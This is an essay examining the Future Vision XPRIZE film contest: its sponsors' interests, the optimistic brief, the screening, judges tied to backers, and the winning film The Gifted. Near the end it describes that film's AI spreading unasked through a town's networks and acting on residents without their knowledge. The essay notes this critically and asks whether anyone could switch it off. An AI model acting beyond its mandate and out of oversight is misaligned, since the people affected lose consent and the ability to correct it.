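XPRIZE announced a total of $3.5 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, broke this down into $2.5 million to turn the winning idea into a feature film, $100,000 in cash for each of five finalists, and $500,000 for prizes to be announced later. Google partnered on the contest with Range Media Partners, a talent management company it also works with on a film initiative called 100 ZEROS. The software company Salesforce was the presenting sponsor. Individual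 backers included Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*.

Another backer, Ben Horowitz, connects the contest with the accelerationists. He co-founded a16z with Marc Andreessen, and in March Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026) named him among the prize's donors. XPRIZE did not mention Horowitz when it thanked its sponsors and McCaleb in August, but the organisers of the final event listed him as a backer. He is also helping to pay for the advertisements in favour of data centres. The size of his gift to the prize is not public, and it may have been small. Still, no accelerationist of his standing is among the known donors to Existential Hope.

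### What Diamandis wanted

Peter Diamandis told Observer that he wanted the prize "to really create inspiration for today's youth", as *Star Trek* did for him in the 1960s. He complained that *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror* all show a terrible future, and asked "why would you want to live there?" On the Existential Hope podcast, he said the films would also give AI systems better stories to learn from.

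According to Observer, he considers this kind of optimism essential for steering public attitudes to AI away from fear and backlash, and expects the fear to cause "social unrest at a significant level". He planned to "flood" YouTube with positive visions by posting every trailer there. He described the contest as "an intentional cultural intervention" in an announcement quoted in *BEAM(ing) Earth for What it's Worth*, eleprocon's call for people to join a group entry.

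Critics who say that people produce hopeful visions to improve AI's reputation can rarely cite an admission, but this comes close to one. Diamandis has been open about his aim, and he may be right that the public is too gloomy, so the contest is advocacy as well as public relations. But Google and Diamandis, who co-founded a venture fund that focuses on AI, would both gain if the contest succeeded. Wood asked entrants to show "the upside of technologically enabled disruptive innovation", which is roughly what her firm invests in.

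Diamandis's diagnosis is also open to question. In *The Next Big Pandemic*, the podcast host James Altucher recounts Diamandis's view that the next pandemic will be one of fear about jobs and AI, after a decade of Hollywood dystopias. Altucher objected because he doesn't find the fears about jobs ridiculous. The month before the contest opened, the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people, and its chief executive cited AI tools. Better films might help if films made people afraid, but they wouldn't remove the cause if the fear comes from layoffs.

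### "A decision, not a feeling"

XPRIZE announced the winner on 25 September at Moonshots LIVE, a one-day event in Los Angeles that Diamandis hosted for about 1,500 people. In *An invitation from befores & afters*, a page for readers of a visual-effects magazine, the organisers wrote that optimism at the event "is a decision, not a feeling". They described people as the future's "authors" and defined optimism as a belief that problems are solvable, together with "the willingness to go solve them".

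The statement resembles Paul Romer's treehouse example, since the organisers expect people to work for a good future. But it does badly on the five questions for optimists. Its only condition is a decision to solve problems, and the organisers assured their guests that "Everyone in this room has already made it." If everyone present has already met the condition, it can't fail. The organisers also didn't say what would happen if a problem proved too hard, or whether anyone should ever wait.

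The guest list suggests whom the organisers expected to solve problems. It included film-makers, novelists, founders of public companies, people who had built AI tools and "Investors writing checks into AI this quarter", but not regulators or voters. The same event awarded $2 million in the Build with Gemini XPRIZE, which gave teams 90 days to build a business with Google's AI. The organisers' position is therefore much like Andreessen's: progress depends on people building things, and the benefits of what they build are hardly in doubt.

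The invitation shows how easily boosters can use the language of conditional optimism. Its line "We are its authors" would fit just as well in a campaign for an international treaty on AI. An invitation does have to flatter its readers, though, and can't be expected to set out a policy.

### The brief

According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, entrants had to submit a three-minute trailer or short film and a treatment (a written outline of the story) of no more than 12 pages. XPRIZE asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity’s technology-enabled future", while Google's own call for entries asked for an "optimistic, technology-forward future".

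A technology-enabled future is one that technology helps make possible, which is close to John Danaher's definition of techno-optimism. "Technology-forward" adds some enthusiasm for the technology itself. With either wording, the brief selected for tone before judging began, because it excluded films in which AI leads to disaster and discouraged films such as one about a town that became happier after banning smartphones.

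Diamandis had promoted abundance for decades and might have written the same brief if he had paid for the contest himself, so Google did not necessarily choose the tone.

The Existential Hope meme prize also asks for hope without setting a condition. Its brief is broader than XPRIZE's, because an entry about global cooperation needs no new technology, but also stricter, because its judges ask whether the future shown is possible. Unlike the Future of Life Institute in its worldbuilding contest, XPRIZE did not ask for plausibility in its launch announcement, but XPRIZE entrants had 12 pages, which is enough to explain how a good future came about.

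Films, unlike posters or slogans, also need something to go wrong. Kelley, in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, understood the assignment as "Not a utopia without stakes" but a future in which humanity faces real danger and works something out, or at least believes it can. This gives a screenwriter a reason to include failures and people who prevent them, even if the sponsors would be content without either.

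### An entrant who called it marketing

In *NUMINA*, the writer Daniel Pinchbeck called the contest "marketing designed to promote the possible benefits of technology and AI" at a time of rapidly growing discontent. He also disagrees with Diamandis about many things, and found Diamandis's reported view that people behave better when someone is watching them "hideous".

He entered anyway. He grew up on *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's novels, and agrees with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler that people can't run away from new technologies and should use them deliberately. He also had a practical reason, since institutions had often refused to fund his work and AI let him make a film about distant planets without a studio. He admitted to feeling queasy about it.

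Pinchbeck's story is set six hundred years from now in Concordia, an interplanetary civilisation without scarcity or disease. AI there is a common civic resource that no company or government owns, though the film was made for a contest that Google sponsored. Pinchbeck saw that such a paradise offers little drama, so he added a threat. Toys, historical records and whole species begin to vanish because a stranded explorer who wants to rule the universe has learned to rewrite history. The heroine, Lyra, stops him without weapons by confronting him with the childhood abandonment that made him want control.

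Pinchbeck meant the story to show that technology alone does not produce a mature civilisation, and that empathy, self-knowledge and restraint matter far more than computing power. Concordia has already cured disease and ended scarcity when the story starts. The brief therefore left room for a film about the limits of technology, provided that the technology had worked first.

His film was not among the five finalists, but only about one entry in 500 was, so this is no evidence of bias. His entry does suggest that the brief affected sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because he distrusts the industry yet spent his time and skill depicting a world in which most of its promises had come true.

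Google could also benefit from the films whatever their plots, because any impressive trailer made with AI advertises AI film-making, even if the story is a warning. Google mentioned Flow, its AI film-making tool, in its call for entries, but also welcomed live action and animation. The organisers encouraged film-makers to use AI for anything except writing the script. Film-makers could also use other companies' tools. Pinchbeck, who mistakenly believed that the rules required AI tools, used a mixture that included Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora and Anthropic's Claude.

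### Screening and the complaints

The contest received more than 2,500 entries by the August deadline and narrowed them to five finalists. Particle.news' *XPRIZE Opens $3.5 Million Future Vision Prize for Optimistic Sci‑Fi on Screen* reported at the launch that Range would help screen the entries and choose the finalists. If it did, Range had far more influence on the result than any judge, because the screening eliminated 99.8% of the films.

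Range also had an interest in the outcome, as it would help produce the winner. That probably made it look for a film that would sell tickets, which need not be one that praises AI. The organisers encouraged entrants to think about commercial appeal too. XPRIZE's *Ben Everard* advertises a session in which Everard, who has produced films starring Chris Pratt and Arnold Schwarzenegger, would explain what makes a project compelling to a producer and "What kills it".

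The screening led to complaints. XPRIZE updated its launch announcement to acknowledge concerns about "the judging process and the content of certain submitted videos". It said that a partner was managing the review of entries, and that XPRIZE had not been directly involved in judging so far but would play an active role in the final phases. It also accepted that some content "may be difficult for viewers to watch", and removed videos it considered inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist.

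XPRIZE did not say who had complained, what they thought was wrong with the judging or which videos it had removed. "Difficult to watch" suggests violent or upsetting material more than criticism of technology companies. But "values" is a broad word, and XPRIZE could have used the same sentence to explain removing a film that was merely too bleak.

According to the update, XPRIZE had lent its name to the contest and left the early judging to a partner it did not name. Range is the obvious candidate. Outsiders could still check part of the screening by comparing the finalists with the trailers that remain on YouTube. If entries in which people restrict AI were common among the losers and absent from the top five, that would suggest entries were selected for their message. The comparison would not cover writers who read the brief and decided not to enter.

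### The judges

In August, XPRIZE (2026) named four judges, including a Google vice-president. According to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026), there were five judges by the final.

| Judge | Occupation | Connection with the backers |
|---|---|---|
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | Astrophysicist | None announced |
| Neal Stephenson | Novelist | None announced |
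| Mira Lane | Vice-president for technology and society, Google | Works for a partner |
| John Zissimos | Chief brand and creative officer, Salesforce | Works for the presenting sponsor |
| Rod Roddenberry | Head of Roddenberry Entertainment | Supported the prize himself |

Three of the five judges, a majority, therefore had a connection with a backer. Roddenberry's interest differed from the other two's because his family's business is *Star Trek*, not AI. Diamandis did not judge. The organisers have not published the votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lane and Zissimos favoured the same film or whether their votes decided the outcome.

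The grand prize winner, *The Gifted*, also came first in an audience award worth $50,000, which is some evidence that the choice was not unpopular with the public. But voters may have been choosing only from films that had already passed the screening, so their agreement is little evidence about the other 2,000 or more films.

### *The Gifted*

The winning film-maker, who goes by Jeff Synthesized, developed the project alone and made the trailer with AI. Its hero is an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her diary and recordings of her voice. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, he succeeds "out of love and code", and the result spreads across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". The summary also describes the film-maker's belief that technology's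 greatest promise lies in empathy and human connection.

Mega describes the plot less warmly, writing that the AI begins to affect the world in unexpected ways. A safety researcher might be more alarmed, because an AI that no resident asked for has spread through the town's networks and is looking after people without telling them. The story is hopeful only because the AI happens to be kind.

*The Gifted* can be read as more than simple praise of technology. It begins with a death that no machine prevented, and it raises the question of whether a copy of a mother is any comfort. The published summaries include none of the usual images of abundance, such as great wealth, lives lasting centuries or emigration to Mars, and a grieving child builds the AI, not a company. But the hope in Google's version suits Google, because the machine is benevolent without anyone having to make it safe, and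 the summary names no condition for this apart from the boy's love.

The clearest influence on Jeff Synthesized's story is the contest brief, which every entrant had to satisfy. A story in which the copied mother harms the town would have been just as original, but unlikely to win a contest for hopeful films. Nothing public suggests that a sponsor told him what to write.

The sponsors will now have more opportunity to influence the story, because so far they have rewarded only a trailer and a treatment. Range and Google are supporting the feature film's development and production. Moonshots LIVE called the $2.5 million a grant, but Mega calls it an equity investment, which would give the investor a share of the film. Mega also says the $100,000 is for developing the screenplay, although XPRIZE had described it as cash. Republic Film, an investment platform, plans to let the public buy a stake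 as well, which the organisers hope will raise at least another $1 million.

Film investors often ask for changes, and even a studio with no interest in technology might want a happier ending. But if XPRIZE published the original treatment, viewers could compare it with the finished film and see whether the mother's unexpected effects on the world had become gentler, and whether anyone in the town could still switch her off.
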